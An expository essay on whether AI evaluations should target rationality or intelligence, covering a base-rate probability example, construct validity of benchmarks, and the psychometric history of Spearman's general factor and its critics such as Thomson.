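# Rationality versus intelligence as targets for AI evaluation

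## What an evaluation target is

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI system can do and how it is likely to behave. The result is usually a number, which testers take as a sign of some quality they care about. That quality is the evaluation's target. Two broad candidates are intelligence and rationality. Intelligence, in the sense common in testing, is a general ability that testers infer from performance on many different tasks. Rationality concerns how well beliefs fit the evidence and choices fit goals.

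Suppose a language model receives 21 grids of abstract shapes, each with one shape missing, and works out the pattern and fills the gap correctly every time. Then it receives a question about a medical test. A disease affects 1 in every 1,000 people. The test detects every case, but it also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease? The model answers 95%, but the right answer is about 2%.

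Counting heads is the easiest way to see why. Imagine that 100,000 people take the test. About 100 of them have the disease, and all 100 test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, but 5% of them, or 4,995 people, test positive too. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 belong to people who are ill, and 100 divided by 5,095 is 1.96%. Bayes' rule, a consequence of the axioms of probability, gives the same result in one line (the vertical bar means "given"):

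P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

The answer of 95% leaves out the base rate, which is how common the disease is before anyone takes the test. A healthy person has a 95% chance of testing negative, and people can easily confuse this with a 95% chance that someone who tests positive is ill. If half of the people taking the test had the disease, 95% would be right to the nearest whole number.

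The most common answer to this version of the problem is the mistaken 95%, according to *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014). An older version left the reader to assume that the test catches every case. Among physicians given that version, 45% said 95% and only 18% said 2%, according to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015). But in another study that Johnson and Tubau describe, the problem gave counts of people instead of percentages (for example, 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive), and 72% of participants got it right. A wrong answer to the percentage version may therefore come from trouble with percentages as much as from a general failure to weigh evidence.

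The model in the example is imaginary. The problem has been in print for decades, so it may have been in a real language model's training text, and the model could answer correctly from recall. Still, uneven performance of this general kind is familiar. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI on a workshop held there, gives the example of an AI system that can solve a complex differential equation but might also insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9.

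### Working definitions

Psychologists and philosophers divide rationality into two kinds. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs and degrees of confidence that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. The model that answered 95% was epistemically irrational, because nothing in the evidence supports that degree of confidence.

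A doctor's decision shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose a treatment gives 20 points of benefit to a patient who has the disease and does 2 points of harm to one who does not. If the chance of disease is 2%, the expected result of treating is 0.02 × 20 − 0.98 × 2, or about −1.6 points, so the doctor should not treat. At 95%, the expected result is about +19 points, so the doctor should. Now suppose the chance is actually 2%. One doctor mistakenly believes it is 95% and treats, which is the right choice given that belief. Another doctor correctly believes it is 2% and wants only what is best for the patient, but makes the wrong choice and treats anyway. An evaluation that recorded only whether the doctor treated the patient would give both the same mark.

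These definitions don't settle whether epistemic rationality requires being right. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), which applies both notions to language models, describes epistemic rationality as producing outputs that are grounded in truth and accurately reflect reality. Stanovich and West require only that beliefs be in proportion to the evidence. The two standards usually give the same result, but if the randomly drawn patient is one of the 2%, then "probably healthy" was a rational belief and also a false one. A tester measuring rationality has to decide how to mark it. The definition of instrumental rationality takes goals as given, so a competent swindler can satisfy it.

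Intelligence is harder to define. In testing, the idea of a general ability rests on a regularity in human scores, which psychologists summarise with a single variable called the general factor. Other definitions are broader. Stanovich and West point out that many conceptions of intelligence include adaptive decision making, which they regard as the core of rationality, although the items on widely accepted intelligence tests look nothing like measures of decision making. Someone who holds the broad view would call the 95% answer a failure of intelligence, and would see the disagreement between the two targets as one about which tasks an intelligence test should contain. The contrast between intelligence and rationality therefore depends on the definitions one chooses, and it is sharpest when intelligence has the narrower sense used in testing.

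### Scores, constructs and targets

An evaluation target is the construct that an evaluation of an AI system sets out to measure. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A test meant to measure that quality produces a score, such as 15 correct answers out of 20.

The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Testers might claim from its score that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anyone can check by asking it some. They might also claim from the same score that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. This second claim needs much stronger support, because mathematical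 reasoning is a construct and no single check would settle whether the system has reached that level.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It distinguishes the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that turns answers into numbers. For the medical question, the phenomenon might be epistemic rationality, the task might be answering probability problems in writing, and the metric might be the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Each choice can go wrong separately. Exact matching, which about 81% of the benchmarks in the review use at least in part, would mark an answer of 3% just as wrong as 95%, even though the first respondent has plainly taken the base rate into account.

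Disagreements about a test can concern the concept or its execution. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that starts with a loose "background concept", narrows it to an explicit definition, and only then moves on to instruments and measurements. People can debate whether a definition of rationality captures what matters without knowing anything about scoring software, or accept the definition and debate the scoring. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI developers often skip the narrowing step, so the definition is left implicit in the instrument and is difficult for outsiders to find.

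Averaging makes the construct even harder to identify. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the arithmetic mean is the default way of combining tasks in several well-known collections, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Suppose one system scores 90 on pattern puzzles and 50 on probability judgements, and another scores 50 and 90. Both average 70, so a hospital choosing between them could not use the average to tell them apart. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that whenever the tasks in a benchmark draw on more than one underlying ability, systems with identical totals can have different ability profiles. Even a score on a single task may not describe the model alone, because it reflects the whole configuration, including the prompt, the tools, the budget and the surrounding software. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes this point about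 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

It is sensible to test a narrow system directly on the tasks that matter, without measuring constructs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, accept that if the goal is a program that drives a car, testers should evaluate its driving. But users bring general-purpose systems tasks that no tester thought of, and a construct that underlies many tasks gives some basis for predicting how the system will do on those. That basis is only as good as the evidence that the construct exists in the system and influences its behaviour, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that constructs found in people carry over to AI.

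### Correlation and validity

Much of that evidence takes the form of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. At +1 the scores fall on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 one score falls steadily as the other rises. Here are five imaginary systems, with the number of problems that each solved out of five:

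| System | Pattern puzzles | Probability problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The average on each test is 3. Multiplying each system's distances from the average on the two tests and adding up the products gives (−2 × 0) + (−1 × −1) + (0 × −2) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 5. The correlation is this sum divided by 10, which is what the sum would be if the two columns matched perfectly, so it is 0.5.

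Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one set of scores (measured as squared distances from the average) that a straight-line prediction from the other set accounts for. Here it is 25%. Squaring shrinks numbers below 1, so correlations can look more impressive than they are. A correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance, and 0.7 means 49%.

Tests that share 25% of their variance may measure different things, or they may be noisy tests of the same thing. If half of the variance in each test is random error, two tests of the same construct will correlate at only about 0.5, which is 25% shared variance. Five systems are also far too few to support any conclusion.

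Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. For a score to be valid, the tasks should cover the construct, not just the part that is easiest to test. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence), correlate less strongly with measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence), and predict the behaviour that the construct implies. A rationality test made up entirely of percentage problems would have weak coverage, and if its scores followed arithmetic skill almost perfectly, it would also fail on discriminant evidence. Repeating the test would not reveal either fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while consistently covering too little of its construct.

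The names of evaluation targets can also mislead. Participants at the Stanford HAI workshop discussed what psychologists call jingle and jangle fallacies. A jingle fallacy treats unrelated things as the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy treats related things as separate because their names differ. Both are risks when evaluating intelligence and rationality. A machine's "reasoning" score may have little to do with reasoning in people, and a new "rationality" test may turn out to be an intelligence test under another name.

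Incremental validity, which is what a score predicts beyond what an existing measure predicts, addresses the second of these worries. Suppose that an intelligence score correlates at 0.6 with the quality of a system's advice in actual use, and so accounts for 36% of the variance in quality. A new rationality score correlates at 0.5 with the same outcome. How much it adds depends on how strongly the two scores correlate with each other. If they are uncorrelated, together they account for 61% of the variance, a gain of 25 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.5, the total is about 41%, a gain of 5 points. If they correlate at 0.83, the total stays at 36% and the rationality score adds practically nothing, although it still correlates with quality at 0.5. A developer who already has the intelligence score would then have little reason to add the rationality test, at least for predicting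 the quality of advice.

The purpose matters because different people use the scores for different decisions. Developers train systems toward the scores they have, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that when a test doesn't measure the capability developers care about, further training becomes "teaching to the test". Regulators also rely on scores, and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Users mostly want to know what they can safely leave to the system. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that users and policymakers don't much care about the result on any particular mathematics benchmark, but do care whether the system can do mathematics.

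The question about the two targets is therefore practical. What would a developer, regulator or user learn from a valid measure of a system's intelligence, and what would they learn from a valid measure of its rationality? If one has to take priority, which would better inform their decisions?

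## How psychologists arrived at general intelligence

Testing for a general ability, rather than for skill at one task, began with tests of people. Hernández-Orallo notes in *AI Evaluation* (2016) that the idea of giving human intelligence tests to machines is as old as AI. Anyone who gives machines these tests adopts the reasoning that led psychologists to treat many different scores as signs of one ability.

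### Sensory tests and their failure

Francis Galton, an English scientist, was the first to try to measure intelligence. He thought that it depended on sharp senses, and in the 1880s he ran a laboratory in London that measured visitors' eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity (Minton, 1998). The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell extended this approach in *Mental Tests and Measurements* (1890), which proposed ten tests that took about an hour in all. Some measured how hard a person could squeeze, how much pressure on the forehead caused pain, how quickly the person reacted to a sound, and how small a difference in weight they could feel. Only the last test, repeating a string of letters after hearing it once, resembles a task on a modern intelligence test.

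Galton added remarks to Cattell's article. He wanted researchers to compare the scores with an independent estimate of each person's powers to find out which measurements were worth making. In today's terms, he was asking for evidence of validity.

Clark Wissler made the comparison at Columbia University, where Cattell then taught, and published it in 1901. He found that students' average grades correlated at −0.02 with their reaction times and at 0.02 with their speed at naming colours. The best of the mental tests, which measured memory for connected text, correlated at 0.19 with average grades, which is less than 4% shared variance. Yet the grades correlated well with each other, at 0.75 for Latin and Greek and 0.58 for Latin and mathematics. The grades had something in common that the tests did not measure. It may not have been entirely intellectual, because the gymnasium grade, which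 depended mostly on attendance, correlated at 0.53 with the average grade.

By then most psychologists had given up on sensory tests, but Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, thought they had done so too soon. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, pointed out that the Columbia examiners took students three at a time through 22 tests in 45 minutes, while also recording the shape of their noses and the colour of their eyes. Hurried measurement adds random error, which pulls correlations towards zero. The students were also a select group. When a university admits only able students, their abilities vary little, and this weakens the correlations between ability and test results. Similarly, height and weight correlate clearly in the general population but much less among people who are all between 175 and 180 centimetres tall. Psychologists call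 this range restriction.

### Binet's scale and the IQ

In 1904 the French government appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on schoolchildren who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. The commission wanted special classes for these children, so it needed a way to identify them. Binet and Théodore Simon, a young physician, tried many short tests on children from schools, hospitals and asylums, and kept 30 that separated the slow learners from the rest.

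Binet and Simon (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, arranged their tests roughly in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. Later tests asked the child to choose between a piece of chocolate and a block of wood, to repeat three digits, and to explain how paper differs from cardboard. The hardest asked for the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. The examination took at most 20 minutes. Binet and Simon tried to exclude the effects of schooling, so no test required the child to read or write.

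Binet and Simon had a broad idea of intelligence, centred on judgement, by which they meant good sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances. They cared less about ordinary mistakes than about absurd ones. They classed one girl as an imbecile, their term for moderate retardation, even though her memory was better than theirs, and concluded that memory and judgement were separate. Much of what they called judgement would now count as rationality. It is unclear whether 30 two-minute tests could capture it, since the scale was judged only by how well it sorted children for the classroom.

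Binet and Simon's scale ranked children, which was enough for practical purposes, but they said it did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. In 1908 they regrouped the tests by age, placing a test at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. Minton notes that American psychologists translated this as "mental age", which suggests a fixed course of development that Binet had not intended.

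The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally based on mental age divided by actual age. William Stern, a German psychologist, proposed this ratio in 1912, and Lewis Terman at Stanford University multiplied it by 100 in his 1916 American revision of the scale. A child of eight with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 10 ÷ 8 × 100 = 125. The formula doesn't work for adults, because average performance stops rising with age. If a typical person of 40 scores the same as a typical person of 20, the formula gives the older person half the IQ.

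Modern tests use a different definition of IQ, which David Wechsler introduced for adults in 1939. Testers compare each person with others of the same age, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, 115 is higher than about 84% of the age group and 130 is higher than about 98%. The scores still rank people, as Binet said of his own scale, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

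An IQ score also combines results from very different tasks. Binet and Simon mixed their tasks to test a wide range of abilities quickly, and had no theory of why a single total should mean anything. Spearman had published such a theory the year before their test appeared.

### Spearman's correlations

Spearman tested 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at an expensive preparatory school, and a mixed group of adults. He wanted to know whether the senses were related to intelligence after all. In the main test he played two notes on a stringed instrument and asked which was higher, making the difference smaller until the person got only about eight out of ten right. Some groups also compared shades of grey and small weights.

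He had no intelligence test to compare with these results, so he collected several estimates of intelligence. At the preparatory school he used examination results, adjusted for age so that older boys did not seem cleverer merely because they had had more lessons. At the village school he asked the teacher to rank the children by cleverness. He also asked the oldest child to rank the others by their common sense outside school, then asked the second oldest to do the same before the two could talk.

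His best-known results come from 22 preparatory-school boys who were taking music lessons. These are the correlations between their places in four school subjects, their discrimination of pitch, and their musical ability:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
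| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold, and they have repeatedly found it in much larger groups. Spearman was just as interested in the order of the correlations, which fall, with few exceptions, from left to right and top to bottom. Classics has the highest correlation with almost everything, including pitch, and music has nearly the lowest. He called this order a hierarchy, and thought the subjects and tests differed mainly in how much each drew on a single shared ability.

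Spearman then tried to remove the effect of measurement error. His correction divides the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself.

To show that this worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man was the better shot, and his rounds correlated with each other at 0.74. The woman's correlated at 0.36, and the man's correlated with the woman's at 0.52. The correction gives 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or almost exactly 1, as it should, because both had aimed at the same bands.

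At the village school, the estimates of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The estimates correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25. The same correction gives slightly more than 1. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the excess had to be error. Spearman averaged in the result of a second correction method and settled on 1.00. He concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was identical to whatever the signs of intelligence had in common. He inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and that each also draws on something specific to itself. He declined to say what the shared function was.

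Spearman had too little data to support so large a claim. He thought the correlations in the table had a probable error of 0.03 or less, meaning that half of all chance deviations would fall within that margin. The standard formula gives about 0.09 for 22 people and a correlation of 0.6. His correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by numbers well below 1. But later studies also found the positive correlations, and he had given psychologists a precise theory to test.

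### The one-factor model

Spearman's theory fits in one line. For each person and each test:

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor. The loading measures how strongly the test score depends on g, and the specific part is everything else that affects the score, including luck on the day. All scores and g have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model assumes that each test's specific part is unrelated to g and to the specific part of any other test.

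It follows that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. On this scale, a correlation is the average product of the two scores. Multiplying the two formulas gives the product of the loadings times g squared, plus several terms that involve specific parts. Those terms average zero because the specific parts are unrelated to everything else. g squared averages 1 because g has a variance of 1, so only the product of the loadings remains.

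Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.9, number series 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and mazes 0.6. The model then predicts these correlations:

| | Vocabulary (0.9) | Number series (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series (0.8) | 0.72 | | |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Mazes (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The numbers fall from left to right and from top to bottom, as they nearly do in Spearman's table. There is also a more exact pattern. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same answer each time:

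0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Under the one-factor model, the products must be equal, because each contains all four loadings exactly once. Their differences, called tetrad differences, are therefore all zero.

Spearman later developed this into a formal test, which is much harder to pass than a check for positive correlations alone. Six correlations can take many different values and still all be positive, but the model has to reproduce them from only four loadings. An investigator can also calculate the loadings from the correlations. For example, multiplying vocabulary's correlations with number series and arithmetic, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.9. If replacing arithmetic with mazes gives the same answer, as it does here, one factor is enough to explain the figures.

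The results from Spearman's 22 schoolboys are mixed. The three products are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34 for classics, English, pitch and music, and 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47 for classics, French, English and mathematics. With so few boys, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

The equality fails when two tests share something besides g. Suppose that working fast improves scores on both arithmetic and mazes, and that this raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. The first product becomes 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.43, and the other two stay at 0.30. The model then needs a group factor, an ability that only some of the tests share.

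Larger sets of tests turned out to need group factors. In *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, Heene (2008) recounts that small batteries at first seemed to satisfy the tetrad condition, that larger ones violated it, and that Spearman himself came to accept group factors for logical, mechanical, psychological and arithmetical abilities. Heene regards this as the refutation of g. It refutes the claim that g explains all the correlations between tests, but not the weaker claim that a general factor exists alongside narrower ones, which has been the subject of most later research.

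### What "the first component explains half the variance" means

Factor analysis is a family of methods that explain a table of correlations with a smaller number of underlying variables. The one-factor model is the simplest case. Principal component analysis is a related method that often produces similar numbers, but it only summarizes the test scores, using the weighted total that preserves as much of the variation between people as possible.

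When two tests are each scaled to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 2, and the first principal component is their sum or average. If the tests correlate at 0.5, this component accounts for 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 units of variance, or 75%. The second component, the difference between the two scores, accounts for the remaining 25%. If the tests didn't correlate at all, any component would account for 50%, so accounting for half the variance wouldn't show that the tests have anything in common.

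The first component's share of the variance means more when there are more tests. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.45) ÷ 10, or about 51%. If they did not correlate at all, it would account for 10%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual range for human test batteries. With ten tests, that corresponds to an average correlation between about 0.33 and 0.56.

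If the first component explains half the variance, one well-chosen total captures half of the differences between people across the whole set of tests. Narrower abilities and error make up the other half. This doesn't mean that half of anyone's ability is general, or that the component causes the scores. Heene points out that a first component by definition explains more variance than any other. Finding one therefore isn't a discovery, but the share of variance it explains is an empirical result. That share mainly reflects how strongly the tests correlate. A single cause could produce those correlations, but so could several other arrangements.

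A component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. In the four-test example, g accounts for 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in the tests, or 57.5% on average, while the first principal component of the same correlations accounts for about 67%. The gap shrinks as tests are added, but with only a handful of tests, a component will make the general factor look larger than it is.

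### From primary abilities to a hierarchy

In 1938 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published an analysis that seemed to make g unnecessary. He had given more than 50 tests to 240 students, and he attributed the correlations between their scores to about seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

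Thurstone and Spearman could find different factors in similar correlations because factor analysis with more than one factor has no unique solution. Suppose one analyst describes a set of verbal and spatial tests using two uncorrelated factors, verbal and spatial. Each verbal test has a loading of 0.8 on the verbal factor and 0.2 on the spatial factor, and each spatial test has the reverse. To find the correlation between two tests, the analyst multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the results. Two verbal tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

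Another analyst describes the same battery with a general factor, on which every test loads about 0.71, and a contrast factor, on which verbal tests load about +0.42 and spatial tests about −0.42. Apart from rounding, this gives the same correlations, so the data give no reason to prefer either description. Choosing between them is called rotation. Thurstone preferred the rotation in which each test loads highly on as few factors as possible, because he found those factors easiest to interpret.

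The general factor returned because Thurstone's own factors correlated. People who did well on one primary ability tended to do well on the others, and in the 1940s Thurstone accepted that factors could correlate. An analyst can then treat the factors as if they were tests. Suppose verbal ability correlates at 0.56 with number ability and 0.48 with spatial ability, and number and spatial ability correlate at 0.42. One higher factor, g, explains all three correlations, with loadings of 0.8 for verbal ability, 0.7 for number and 0.6 for spatial. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.9 on verbal ability would then have a loading of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on g. In this model g influences the test only through verbal ability, whereas in Spearman's original model it influenced tests directly.

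Starting in the 1940s, Raymond Cattell, who was not related to the Cattell of the sensory tests, divided general ability into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people acquire through experience. A puzzle with abstract shapes and a missing piece mainly tests fluid intelligence, and a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallised intelligence. The two correlate in the general population, but fluid ability begins to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up for decades. A single IQ score can therefore stay steady while the abilities it combines change in opposite directions.

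John Carroll, an American psychologist, brought these lines of work together in 1993. He used the same methods to reanalyse more than 460 sets of test data that other researchers had collected over several decades. He found three levels of ability. The lowest level contained about 70 narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span. The middle level contained eight broad abilities, including fluid and crystallised intelligence, memory, visual and auditory perception, and speed, and the top level contained only g.

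In the late 1990s psychologists combined Carroll's scheme with the one Cattell had developed with his student John Horn. The makers of many current intelligence tests use the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to decide what to include. Most versions keep g at the top, but Horn never accepted it. Heene quotes him as writing, late in his life, that a century of research had found no factor general to all abilities. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) nonetheless describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence at its top. Psychologists agree more about this hierarchy than about what g is, and they have proposed several explanations of the positive manifold that involve no single general ability.

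### One g or several

In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether different batteries of tests measure the same g. If each battery had its own g, a high score on one would do little to predict the score on another. Their sample was 436 adults who had taken three separate batteries, 42 tests in all. They estimated a general factor from each battery and correlated the three factors. Krakauer reports the correlations as above 0.95, and in the study they were 0.99 or higher.

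The design also let Johnson and colleagues correlate the factors directly, because they had scores on all three batteries from the same people. Some researchers had instead inferred that two batteries measure the same g because their first components give similar weights to similar tests. Heene shows with a simple case that this inference is invalid, because two sets of tests can have identical correlations within each set, and so identical weights, even if no test in one set correlates with any test in the other.

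A 2008 follow-up compared five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Nearly all the correlations between the general factors were again at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved a battery of only four very similar reasoning tasks with abstract figures. A good estimate of g seems to require a varied battery, because the peculiarities of similar tasks don't cancel out.

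These correlations are between estimated factors, from which the statistical model has removed measurement error. A person's actual scores on two IQ tests agree less closely. The studies rule out the possibility that g is a different quantity in each new test, but they don't show that it is a single mechanism in the brain.

### Predicting school and work

Binet designed his scale for schools, and school performance is still what intelligence tests predict best. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found that a general factor from tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national examination results at 16, or 66% shared variance. Ordinary school grades are noisier. A 2015 review of 240 samples by Bettina Roth and colleagues put the correlation between grades and intelligence at 0.54, after correcting for error and range restriction.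 Part of the agreement comes from overlapping content, since many intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* reports that adding narrower abilities to g improves long-term forecasts of important outcomes.

The evidence on job performance is less clear. Krakauer repeats the usual summary that g strongly predicts job performance, and cites research from 1997. The best-known figure is from 1998, when Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reworked the evidence and estimated 0.31. In 2023 another team led by Sackett looked only at studies from this century and estimated 0.22. These correlations correspond to about 26%, 10% and 5% shared variance.

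The first two estimates differ mainly because of the corrections. The correlation of 0.51 between test scores and job performance is a corrected figure. Researchers typically observe a correlation closer to 0.25, then adjust it for the same two problems that Spearman saw in the Columbia data. Suppose, for example, that the observed correlation is 0.25 and supervisors' ratings of performance have a reliability of 0.5. Dividing the correlation by the square root of 0.5 raises it to 0.35. If applicants' scores also spread 1.5 times as widely as those of the people hired, correcting for this range restriction raises it further, to about 0.49.

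Sackett and colleagues objected to how earlier researchers had made the second correction. In most of the studies, employers had tested existing employees, whom they had not chosen using the test, so the range of scores was probably not much narrower than among applicants. Without that correction, the example stays at 0.35. In 2023 In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that existing employees are also a selected group, and that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. The drop to 0.22 in recent studies may have a different cause, such as changes in the kind of work people do.

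All of these estimates are positive, and even a correlation of 0.22 can be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people. But it leaves about 95% of the variation in job performance unexplained.

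## Objections to the general factor in people

Psychologists disagree about what causes the positive manifold, though hardly any dispute that it exists. Spearman's critics have found several ways it could arise without the shared mental function he inferred.

### Two meanings of g

Psychologists use g to mean two things. Psychometric g is a summary of the correlations between test scores, and an analyst can always calculate one when the correlations are all positive. Psychological g is a cause inside the person that makes scores on different tests rise and fall together. Spearman suggested that this cause was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of the nervous system, brain size, and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Krakauer points out that the main rival theories accept a limited form of psychometric g but deny psychological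 g.

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue that the correlation between mental abilities doesn't show that a person uses one general ability for different tasks, because a correlation describes differences between people and can't be observed in one person. For example, if a man called John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his head, but he didn't necessarily use one general ability for both tasks. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would no longer have a g.

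Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g in the late twentieth century, agreed with part of this. He wrote in 1998 that g is not a mental process such as learning or memory. He thought it reflected something that affects all such processes, probably the speed of mental operations. So a defender of g needn't believe in an organ of general intelligence, but does have to claim that some property varies between people and affects their performance on nearly every test.

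Psychologists have not agreed on what that property is. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, is a promising candidate but explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Performance on simple mental tasks correlates with IQ at less than 0.30. Psychologists may still identify the property, but the search would be less pressing if the positive manifold could arise without a single cause.

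### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that test scores can correlate without a general factor. He made up scores by throwing dice. Each die stood for an independent influence on performance, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice that counted towards it. When two tests share dice, their scores correlate. The expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' dice counts. One of Thomson's tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or about 0.24.

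Thomson built ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several but never more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and treated each boy's totals as his test marks. Thomson then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which should come out close to 1 if one exists. It averaged 1.04. Anyone who didn't know the marks came from dice would have taken them as further evidence for a general factor.

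Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did share a general factor, represented by 19 dice common to all of them. These correlations differed from those of the first set by only 0.016 on average. He estimated that telling the two arrangements apart would require data from more than a thousand boys, whereas Spearman's best-known table was based on 22 boys.

Spearman objected in print, comparing Thomson's experiment to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson admitted that he had chosen the arrangement, but argued that Spearman's calculations could not rule out such arrangements. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, and called the question entirely open as far as the mathematics went.

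### Random overlap

Thomson's later theory needed no special arrangement. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random share of them, with demanding tests drawing on a larger share.

Suppose there are 100 equally important processes, and that vocabulary draws on 81% of them, number series on 64%, arithmetic on 49% and mazes on 36%. The chance that any one process serves both vocabulary and number series is 0.81 × 0.64, so the two tests should share about 51.84 processes. Dividing by √(81 × 64), which is 72, gives a correlation of 0.72. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares and N is the number of processes, the general formula is:

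expected correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

The number of processes cancels out, although the actual overlap will stay closer to its expected value when there are thousands of them. The same calculation works for the other five pairs of tests. Because the shares here are the squares of the one-factor model's loadings (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), all six correlations are identical to those that model produced. The tetrad differences are therefore zero, and Spearman's strict test cannot distinguish the two theories.

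With only four tests, about 9% of the processes would serve all of them by chance, and someone might call those a small general factor. With ten tests that each draw on half of the processes, only about one process in a thousand would serve all ten, yet every pair of tests would have an expected correlation of 0.5. The first principal component would account for 55% of the variance, well within the usual range for human test batteries.

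In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) fitted a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores. They found it statistically indistinguishable from the g model, although the two models imply very different things about how the brain works.

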